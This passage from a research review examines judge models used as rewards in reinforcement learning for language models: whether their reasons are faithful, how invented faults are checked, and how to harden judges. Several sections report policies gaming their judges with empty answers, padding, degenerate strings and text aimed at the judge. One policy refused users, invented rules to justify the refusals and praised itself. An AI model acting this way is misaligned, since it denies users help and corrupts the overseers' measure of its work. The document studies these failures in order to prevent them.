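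The verdict reward also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 18% to 62%. The team suggests that the judge often picks a winner and then praises it, which would make the reasons unfaithful as well as superficial. With the combined reward, that share was 0.05%.

Training with the judge that gave better reasons also produced a better policy, at least for creative writing. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy scored 41.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.1% after training with the judge that gave better reasons. On the test's hard prompts, the two trained policies scored 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

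These gains don't show that sound reasons by themselves make a judge more accurate. The combined reward also gives the judge a list of what experts noticed in each case, which could have improved its verdicts by teaching it what to look for. Either way, the practical advice is to collect experts' reasons along with their labels. *AdvancedMathBench* applies the idea to proofs. The model that grades its verifier compares the errors the verifier reports with those experts marked, and accepts different wording if the underlying error is the same.

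### Checking that the reported faults exist

A developer without expert explanations can still ask whether the faults a judge reports are real. OpenAI had to deal with invented faults from CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, recorded the bugs and ranked critiques of the altered code.

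CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. Its training made both less common than in ChatGPT's critiques, but they were still frequent.

Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A reward based only on the verdict can't distinguish real bugs from invented ones. For example, if a judge lists five faults in a wrong solution, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of being real, there is a 33% chance that all five are invented. The judge would still be rewarded, because it correctly called the solution wrong.

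McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by sampling 28 critiques and varying the bonus for longer ones when choosing among them. They didn't know which setting would lead to the best policy. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

DeepSeek built a check on invented faults into the judge's reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with fatal errors. Their initial reward depended on the format of the output and on how close the judge's score $s'$ was to an expert's score $s$:

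$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

They saw that a judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the faults. Experts therefore rated a sample of the judge's analyses, and the team trained a second judge to predict those ratings. It checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its own rating multiplies the first judge's reward:

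$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the first judge correctly gives a proof 0 but bases this on a gap that doesn't exist, the score part is still 1. A rating of 0 from the second judge now cancels that 1.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so they seem to have become sounder. The scores were no more accurate than before, whereas in the Alibaba experiment both accuracy and agreement with human reasons rose. But the 0.85 and 0.96 came from the second judge, and training had rewarded the first judge for getting high ratings from it. Part of the increase could therefore reflect analyses that the second judge rates highly and an expert wouldn't. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after this training would show whether they became sounder.

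The second judge also examines only the faults that the first one reports. If the first judge overlooks a fault, only the score part of the reward can penalise the omission.

Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and they came to rely on this to label proofs. For each new proof, the judge writes many analyses, and the second judge confirms or rejects the faults they report. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or 1 if no fault is confirmed. This method replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks.

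The reasons also matter when the finished model works on its hardest problems. It repeatedly revises a pool of 64 proofs using its own analyses, and it favours analyses that report faults. An invented fault could therefore prompt it to rewrite a sound argument. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the team didn't run the same search with a judge trained on scores alone, so the benefit of the check remains unknown.

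How well a second judge works probably depends on its training and on what it has to check. In one case in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, a general model read a whole analysis that contradicted itself and found no errors. A mechanical check of one stage found the contradiction.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a second pass, with less success. They took one of their 16 checks of each solution, choosing one whose overall verdict matched the majority, and had their 32B checking model criticise and revise it. A 14B judge trained on the revised checks scored 63.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.0 without the revision. The same untrained model wrote and reviewed the checks, while DeepSeek's second judge had been trained on expert ratings. ProcessBench would also not measure any improvement in the reasons.

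### Changing the rationale to see whether the verdict moves

Reading a rationale can show that it is false, but not whether the verdict depended on it. Testing for dependence requires changing the rationale, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. Researchers have removed rationales, cut them short, moved them after the verdict, and corrupted them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used the cutting method on models that solve problems. They stopped a model's reasoning after each of its $T$ tokens and made it answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its final answer after $k$ tokens, their measure is

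$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Applied to a judge of step 3, the measure would be close to 0 if the probability of "No" was 0.95 before the rationale and 0.96 after it. It would be higher if the probability stayed at 0.40 until the judge wrote that the tax base was 30.

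The team trained a 3B model on 40 reasoning tasks, one at a time, rewarding only right answers. The measure fell on 19 of them and finished below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The answers depended more on the reasoning when the team first fine-tuned the model on a few good reasoning texts or added the measure to the reward.

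The experiment raises a concern about step judges trained by reinforcement learning, because rewarding the right verdict has the same form as rewarding the right answer. Yu and colleagues also favoured tasks with more than two possible answers, whereas a judge usually chooses between two verdicts, which may make it easier to settle on one before writing anything.

The simplest test on judges is to remove the rationale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that scored answers and compared them in pairs, first with an explanation and then without. Without the explanation, the judges generally became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

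The nearest equivalent for step judges is to train one judge with reasons and one without. StepWiser's 7B judge scored 12.6 points higher on ProcessBench with reasons, so at least some of its verdicts must depend on having written something. But when Rahman and colleagues compared two judges on labels from the same step-by-step vote, the one that wrote reasons scored lower, at 65.7 against 67.5. Neither comparison shows whether a given verdict depends on what its rationale says, since writing also gives a judge more computation.

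Another way to keep the explanation from influencing the verdict is to ask for the verdict first, since a language model writes from left to right. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written before the verdict, critiques written after it and no critique. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, and small policies trained on the resulting rewards.

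Putting the critique last produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings: all eight with a 3B judge but only four of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. Many of the differences were small. The team suggests that a weak judge can mislead itself by writing an inaccurate critique. If so, those critiques did affect the verdicts and made them worse.

The same experiment shows why agreement between a rationale and a verdict is poor evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale. Another model checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, it found more agreement when the critique was written after the verdict and so could not have influenced it.

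Corrupted reasons supplied to a judge can change its verdict. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) gives a verifier a passage, a proposed answer and a rationale, and changes only the rationale. Some versions name the wrong person or thing, and others contradict the answer. These changes affected the verifier's judgement of whether the passage supports the answer. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the instructions didn't ask the verifier to check the rationale. The verifier hadn't written these rationales, so the result doesn't show that a judge uses the reasons it writes itself.

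Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked judges to compare summaries from language models and older software, and varied the labels that gave each summary's source. These labels should have been irrelevant, but swapping them or adding a meaningless badge changed the verdicts. The explanations changed to match the labels, and cited qualities of the text even though a label had affected the choice. The judges were much less sensitive to labels when they had to write notes with quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not edit.

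*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* comes closest to such a test on step judges. Its researchers examined Qwen3-8B's mistakes as a judge on ProcessBench. The judge tended to restate the faulty calculation without redoing it when it wrongly accepted a step, and to treat awkward wording as an error when it wrongly rejected one. The researchers suspected that the judge leans towards a verdict before it starts writing about a step.

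To test this, they found flawed solutions that the judge sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They recorded the model's internal activations at the paragraph break before it discussed that step, and subtracted the average for acceptances from the average for rejections:

$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{reject}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accept}}$$

Adding this difference to the activations at every paragraph break made the judge stricter. At the best setting, the judge missed 33.3% fewer errors on the MATH problems. A similar adjustment towards leniency cut false alarms by 56.5%, but each adjustment tended to increase the opposite kind of mistake.

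The judge's state before it writes therefore influences the verdict, but it also influences the rationale. In one example, the unadjusted judge accepted a wrong expression. After the adjustment, it redid the sum, got $x + 59$ where the solution had $x + 44$, and rejected the step. The verdict may well have depended on that calculation, and the adjustment may only have made the judge more likely to do it.

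A direct test of whether a step judge uses its reasons would edit the text of its own rationale without intervening on its activations. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The edits would need some care because the rationale often already contains the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that reason before choosing a verdict and concludes that the final word merely copies the verdict already stated in the reasoning. Changing "so 4 is wrong" to "so 4 is right" would probably flip the verdict, but would show only that the judge can copy its last sentence.

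A better edit would change a premise and let the judge write the conclusion. In the shirt rationale, a researcher could replace "that price is 30" with "that price is 40" and delete everything after it. If the judge then accepts a tax of 4, its verdict depended on the premise. If it still rejects the step, the premise may have been irrelevant to the verdict, or the judge may have corrected the planted error, so the researcher would have to read the rest of the new rationale to tell which.

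## Whether written reasons make the reward harder or easier to game

If a judge's verdict depends on the reasons it writes, a policy that can influence those reasons can influence its own reward. That might make the judge easier to game than one that only returns a score. But a judge that works through the arithmetic before giving a verdict might be harder to fool with confident wording. Published experiments support both possibilities, but the two most often contrasted don't involve judges that score steps.

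### The two arguments

Written reasons may make the reward harder to game. A classifier's score can depend on any feature that accompanied correct steps in its training data, such as confident wording or a tidy layout, and a policy can produce those features without getting the step right. A judge that gives reasons writes more specific claims about the step before scoring it. Once it has written that 10% of 30 is 3, a tax of 4 in step 3 of the shirt solution contradicts its own reasons, however confident the step sounds.

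Written reasons may make the reward easier to game because the judge's text continues from the policy's, so misleading wording can carry over into the rationale, like the false premise about sales tax in the introduction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They also think that training only on right-or-wrong labels teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant features, whereas learning to produce whole texts leaves more room for accidental associations.

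Both arguments concern the same quantity. Let $x$ be the problem and the solution up to the step being judged, and let $v$ be a rationale the judge might write. The average reward for the step is

$$\bar{r}(x) = \sum_v P(v \mid x)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid v, x)$$

Suppose 90% of the judge's rationales for step 3 point out the wrong tax base, and the judge then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05. The other 10% check only the multiplication, and "Yes" gets 0.95. The average reward is 0.14. If rewording the step raises the share that check only the multiplication to 60%, the average rises to 0.59, although the mathematics is still wrong. Rewording should change those percentages little if rationales make gaming harder, and a lot if they make it easier.

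*RL Tango* gives another reason to expect resistance to gaming. Sampling the verdict as text makes the reward partly random, so a trick may not work every time. But randomness doesn't change the average reward, and over many updates training follows the average. Training therefore favours a trick if it scores higher on average than honest attempts. Suppose the judge gives correct solutions 0.95 on average and ordinary wrong ones 0.14. If 70% of honest attempts are right, they average about 0.71, which beats the 0.59 from misleading wording. If only 10% are right, they average 0.22, and training favours the misleading wording.

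The Tango policy outperformed one trained with PRIME, a classifier PRM that also learns alongside its policy, but the team measured only the policies' accuracy, so the result doesn't show which policy fooled its judge more often. Most of the reward also came from matching known final answers.

An early test of the argument that written reasons make a reward harder to game used biased data instead of training a policy. It involved Con-J, a judge of whole answers that learns from its own contrasting written judgements. The 2024 Con-J paper reported that the judge resisted injected biases better than a scalar reward model did. This is an easier test than training a policy against the judge, because a policy can find new weaknesses during training.

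### What policies do to judges that only score

Policies also learn to exploit judges that score steps without writing reasons, so any claim about the effect of written reasons needs a comparison with those judges. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5B policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a classifier PRM's scores as the only reward. They did this with two PRMs, a 1.5B model from Skywork and a 7B model from the Qwen team.

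The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success at each step, so the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

The Qwen PRM detects wrong steps, so the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. This policy wrote an opening sentence with no mathematics and stopped. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad a solution, as Cheng and colleagues intended with PURE, but a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step to lower the minimum.

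Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork policy's reward came from style by having a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% can't reflect much real improvement either, since the policy solved so few problems.

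Tests on fixed text showed little sign of this. When the team reworded ordinary solutions, the Qwen judge and a 7B version of the Skywork judge changed most of their scores by less than 0.1. The Qwen judge was also good at noticing a false assumption inserted into a solution, though this doesn't help against solutions that make no claims. It lowered its score by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for the 7B Skywork judge.

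A direct attack was also misleading, because it failed against the Qwen judge even though that judge gave a policy a perfect reward for an empty opening. The team used the judges' gradients to search for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best sequence raised the small Skywork judge's average score from 0.31 to 0.92, but the same method slightly lowered the Qwen judge's, from 0.29 to 0.25.

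The AIME problems in this test were far too hard for a 1.5B policy, so honest attempts earned almost no reward. With 30 problems, an accuracy of 3% to 4% means about one correct answer. Exploitation also happens on easier problems. *VeriGate* trained a policy on MATH problems using one PRM score per solution, and the PRM's reward rose rapidly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The paper's example solution is laid out in orderly steps but contains a basic error.

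### Judges that check a final answer

Huang and colleagues studied judges with a simpler job, deciding whether a policy's final answer matches a known one. Hand-written rules check each answer first, and the judge checks only those the rules reject, such as a correct answer in an unusual format. The team trained a 7B policy with several judges and had GPT-4o grade each saved version's answers to 1,000 training problems. GPT-4o was the reference judge, a stronger checker whose grades did not affect the reward and so could show whether a rising reward reflected more correct answers.

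One judge was a 1.5B reasoning model fine-tuned for the task. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the reward it gave jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had begun to output meaningless text instead of answers. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from training with the rules alone.

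The team ran the same training with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and there was no late collapse.

These two runs are the main evidence that written reasons make a judge easier to game, but they aren't a matched pair because the judges differ in size and training. A third run used the 1.5B reasoning model before fine-tuning as the judge. That judge also writes reasons, but the policy didn't exploit it and reached 57.3%.

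Huang and colleagues then tested a wider range of judges on wrong answers to 471 problems, with the answers disguised or padded in various ways. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the six kinds of attack the paper covers in most detail.

| Judge | Size | Reasons first | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5B | No | 0.1% |
| xVerify | 3B | No | 0.4% |
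| General-Verifier | 1.5B | Yes | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B | Yes | 18.4% |
| The same model, fine-tuned by the team | 1.5B | Yes | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32B | Yes | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72B | Yes | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | Yes | 0.5% |

Among the small judges, those that answer directly are far harder to fool than those that write reasons first. Training might explain the difference, but size doesn't, because the most resistant judge is also the smallest. The xVerify judges, which answer directly, all share a training method that the reasoning judges don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of omitting written reasons.

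The large judges make me-too conclusions about rationales risky.

The 72B Qwen2.5 model, which reasons before judging, accepted about as few wrong answers as xVerify-3B, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted over thirty times as many. A model that reasons first can therefore strongly resist gaming, at least if it is large enough and suitably trained.

The acceptance rates also don't match well with what happened in training. The original 1.5B model accepted 18.4% of the wrong answers, yet the policy never exploited that model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the model's flaws. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the same policy finding similar flaws in the fine-tuned version.

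A fairer test asks the same model to judge with and without reasoning. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, not the GenPRM team) reports such a test on answers that had no content. Reasoning first and voting over five samples cut the rate of wrong acceptances from 66.8% to 50.9% for a 72B judge but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for a 7B judge.

### Judges that grade open-ended answers

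The strongest evidence that written reasons make the reward harder to game comes from general user requests, which have no single right answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge to score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of those scores.

The direct judges learned to predict the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised with GRPO, where a readable score $\hat{s}$ earned

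$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

if the reference judge had given $s$. An error of one point costs about 0.01, and an error of nine points costs the whole reward. In practice, this second stage mostly taught the judges to follow the output format.

The team then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps on the judges' scores. Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up exploiting it. The training judge's scores kept climbing, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores peaked and then fell. Larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

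With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Accuracy on fixed responses doesn't explain the difference. The table shows several judges' agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
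| Direct, 14B, given grading criteria by the reference judge | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained with GRPO only | 85.1 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained with GRPO only | 86.0 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The direct judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement with the reference judge in the table, and policies still exploited it. The 4B reasoning judge that had imitated the reference judge agreed with it less than either direct judge did, but policies trained with this reasoning judge kept improving by the reference judge's standard.

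Writing reasons before scoring didn't by itself stop policies from exploiting a judge. The judges trained only with GRPO also wrote reasons, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the direct judges. At 4B, the judge that was exploited and the one that wasn't differed by less than one point of agreement. Resistance to exploitation seems to depend on whether the judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning.

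Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies exploited the 43-token version most severely. The 200-token version produced stronger policies, but on average they were still weaker than those from the 982-token version. Agreement also rose with length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of a more accurate judge.

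### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 responses from their most successful policy, an 8B Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every response, the policy declined the user's request, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and added text praising its own response. The reference judge gave these responses high scores, and it still failed to detect the behaviour after the team rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

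The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, GPT-4.1 gave the policy a score of 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The policy did less well on the hard prompts, scoring 39.1%. The other two policies didn't reach this level on Arena Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the base models.

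Judges that compare two responses instead of scoring one showed the same pattern. A policy trained with a direct comparison judge exploited that judge, while a policy trained with a reasoning judge did well under the reference judge. The second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, and it also relied on text aimed at the judge.

So the rising scores don't show that the policies got better at helping users. A reasoning judge that has learned to reason like the reference judge probably shares many of its errors, and a policy that exploits a shared error raises its score from both. A direct judge matches the reference judge less closely and makes different errors, so exploiting those doesn't raise the reference judge's score. On this reading, the experiment shows that written reasons made the small judges better substitutes for gpt-oss-120b when policies were trained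 against them. That is useful if the reference judge is reliable, but gpt-oss-120b was not reliable in this experiment.

The slow early rise may have reflected real improvement. Checking this would require human ratings of the policies at several points in training.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of "gamed". For Huang and colleagues, a policy games a judge when the judge accepts wrong answers. Their reference judge was given the right answer and agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 1,000. For Liu and colleagues, a policy games a judge when the reference model's scores stop rising with the judge's. If the standard is instead whether the response is good, the policy Liu and colleagues examined also gamed its reasoning judge, and the two studies' findings conflict less.

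The studies still disagree about direct judges. Policies exploited every direct judge in Liu and colleagues' study, while xVerify resisted exploitation. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Comparing an answer with a known one leaves few ways to be wrong, and a judge can do it reliably without much reasoning. A rationale therefore adds little except more text for the policy to influence. By contrast, the quality of an open-ended response depends on many things, and a direct judge has to combine them all in one prediction.

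Mathematical steps are an intermediate case. The judge usually has no reference answer, but it can recompute a sum or test a claim. The argument that written reasons make the reward harder to game relies on this kind of check, so if it holds anywhere, it should hold for mathematical steps.

A judge's training also affects how easily it can be gamed, whether or not it writes reasons. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two PRMs built from the same model and data, one trained with supervision and one without. The policy trained with the supervised PRM learned to produce empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM began to exploit it much later and wrote longer responses. When the researchers kept the supervised training method but used labels from the unsupervised PRM, the trivial exploit disappeared. The labels alone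 can therefore determine whether a policy finds an easy exploit, as fine-tuning did for Huang and colleagues' 1.5B judge and imitation did for Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges.

Model size also matters, though less predictably. StepWiser's results with a 1.5B judge suggest that a small judge may gain little from reasons it writes badly. The 72B mathematics model in Huang and colleagues' table shows that size alone does not prevent gaming.

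It also helps to distinguish errors that a policy can reproduce from errors that it can't. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that this matters more than how often a judge is wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, and that its errors are otherwise random. The average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one is then

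$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so $J$, the difference, is 0.7. Training still favours right answers, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7B policy reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, an 8B Llama policy collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

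Suppose the judge makes almost no mistakes, except that it always accepts an empty answer. Its $J$ on ordinary answers is close to 1, but a policy can still earn the full reward by learning to write nothing.

Written reasons affect both random and systematic errors in the reward. Sampling a rationale adds random errors, which training can often tolerate. The bigger risk is that rationales respond to the policy's cues in the same way every time, and the bigger benefit is that they reliably catch errors a classifier would miss. Average accuracy on a fixed test set combines all these effects, which is one reason neither Huang's nor Liu's accuracy figures predicted what happened in training.

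Results don't all agree, even on similar tasks. In the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, training with direct judges usually produced the better policy. But a learned judge also evaluated the policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's errors would have scored higher in the evaluation too.

### Step judges with and without rationales

Rahman and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched test for step judges. They used each of the two 14B judges compared in the previous section to train the same 7B policy with GRPO. The judges share a base model and step labels, but only one writes rationales. The reward was 1 if the judge's final verdict on the solution was "Yes" and the solution followed the required format, and 0 otherwise.

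| Reward | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Check of the final answer | 43.9% |
| Step judge without rationales | 44.1% |
| Step judge with rationales | 47.4% |

The judge that wrote rationales had the lower ProcessBench score, but the policy trained with it scored higher on all six benchmarks. The lead was only one problem on each of the two AIME competitions, but 13 problems out of 500 on MATH-500. The size of the effect is uncertain because the team also reports a lead of 7.1 points on three of these benchmarks, while the scores behind the table imply about 3.

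The rationales may have made the judge harder to game, but the comparison measured only the policies' accuracy, not how often each judge rewarded wrong solutions as training went on. The better result could also have come from a judge that was more informative on the solutions this particular policy wrote.

The same experiments show that policies can exploit a step judge that writes reasons. Without strict format rules, the policy added unrelated material to its solutions, and the judge graded that material instead. The policy received perfect rewards while its test accuracy was close to zero. Writing a rationale for each step evidently didn't help the judge detect that it was grading the wrong material. A simple format check stopped the exploit.

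Other exploits involved the number of steps. When the reward included the share of steps judged correct, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. Under a different formula, it put the whole solution into one step. These patterns come mostly from how the formula combines the scores, and a classifier's scores would create the same incentives, although Rahman and colleagues describe the patterns as unique to generative rewards. One weakness did come from the judge, which struggled with very long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so added length could hide errors from it.

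No published experiment appears to have trained the same policy on matched step judges, with and without rationales, and measured how far each judge's reward drifted from actual correctness. Rahman and colleagues already have much of what this experiment would need, including both judges and training problems with known answers, which they used for the final-answer baseline. Comparing each judge's verdicts with those answers throughout training would show which judge rewarded more wrong solutions. Finding flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer would still require expert readers.

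## Testing and hardening a judge before it is used in training

Neither a judge's test accuracy nor its written reasons reliably predicts how well it will work in training, so a team that wants to train on a step judge has to test that judge with the policy it will train. Some tests can run before training, but others have to run during it because the judge's errors change as the policy does. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

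### Finding the flaw a policy will reach first

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can only learn to use the ones it happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a measurement. For each kind of degenerate answer, they measure how often the judge accepts it (the false-positive rate, or FPR) and how often the starting policy writes it (the propensity, $\hat{p}$). With $N$ samples per training step, the flaw's exposure is

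$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The expected number of false rewards per training step is the number of samples multiplied by how often the policy writes a given wrong answer and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 samples per step, a wrong answer that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 false rewards. Another that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The second reveals a worse flaw in the judge, but training reinforces the first sooner because it earns more false rewards per step.

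The team measured the false-positive rates by submitting 14 strings, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as answers to 471 problems. They measured the propensities by sampling each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of training problems. They then trained a 1.5B policy with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges. They counted a flaw as exploited when the share of outputs that used it and passed despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

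Exploitation occurred in 12 of these runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In six further runs, the team planted just two flaws, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure had either the lower false-positive rate or the lower propensity. The policy exploited the higher-exposure flaw first in all six. One of these runs was close to the example above, with exposures of 3.3 and 1.35, and the policy was exploiting the higher-exposure flaw by step 60.

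The result also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy, discussed in the previous section, exploited a fine-tuned 1.5B judge but not the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 13%. When the same starting policies were trained on hard problems with each judge, they exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

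Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, meaning those the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This is because GRPO compares answers within a group, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 if the judge accepts two out of eight, but only 0.77 if it accepts five. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones, so a successful exploit earned a much larger advantage on hard problems.

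An exploit also fails some of the time, and those failures count against it. If $q$ is the judge's acceptance rate over all answers, the average advantage of an exploit is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For an exploit that succeeds 61% of the time, this is about 0.98 when $q$ is 0.21 and −0.06 when $q$ is 0.64. On easy problems, an honest attempt earns as much as the exploit. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

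Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six two-flaw runs, the policy later switched to the other planted flaw. Once the first exploit appears in most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit, so only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Blocking a known flaw with a rule may not help much. When the team blocked the flaw that had dominated an earlier run, the policy exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

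The evidence comes from one small policy, and the team planted most of the flaws. Before the team planted them, only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns, and the control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In the main runs, degenerate strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. All seven judges compared a final answer with a known answer.

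A team with a step judge would need its own list of degenerate solutions. The list could start with patterns from the experiments described earlier, such as an opening with no mathematics, a whole solution packed into one step, and unrelated material for the judge to grade instead. It should also include a confident false premise, such as "sales tax applies to the list price". If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, it will probably appear fewer than 0.2 times on average in a training step of 256 samples. That makes the listed patterns less of a concern, but a policy may find others during training.

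### Checking whether the judge prefers the better solution

A judge can reject every degenerate answer and still rank ordinary solutions badly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measures this with selection error, the chance that a judge prefers the worse of two texts, counting a tie as half an error. It also records whether the judge's scores are too high or too low on average.

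The researchers used a task where the true score can be computed. A policy model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and cites the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features each decision depended on. The researchers then trained a 4B policy model using deliberately flawed scorers as the reward, and tracked the true score during training.

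One scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It ranked the worse text higher 20.8% of the time, and its scores were too high. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The scorer's reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

A language model used as a judge had a selection error of 9.0% and scored slightly too low. The policy trained with it reached a true score of 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average from training on the exact score. This was a single run, but it supports the team's advice to prefer a judge that errs towards low scores. When the team repeated the study with other software and models, scorers that erred towards high scores still did more damage, though the amount varied a lot.

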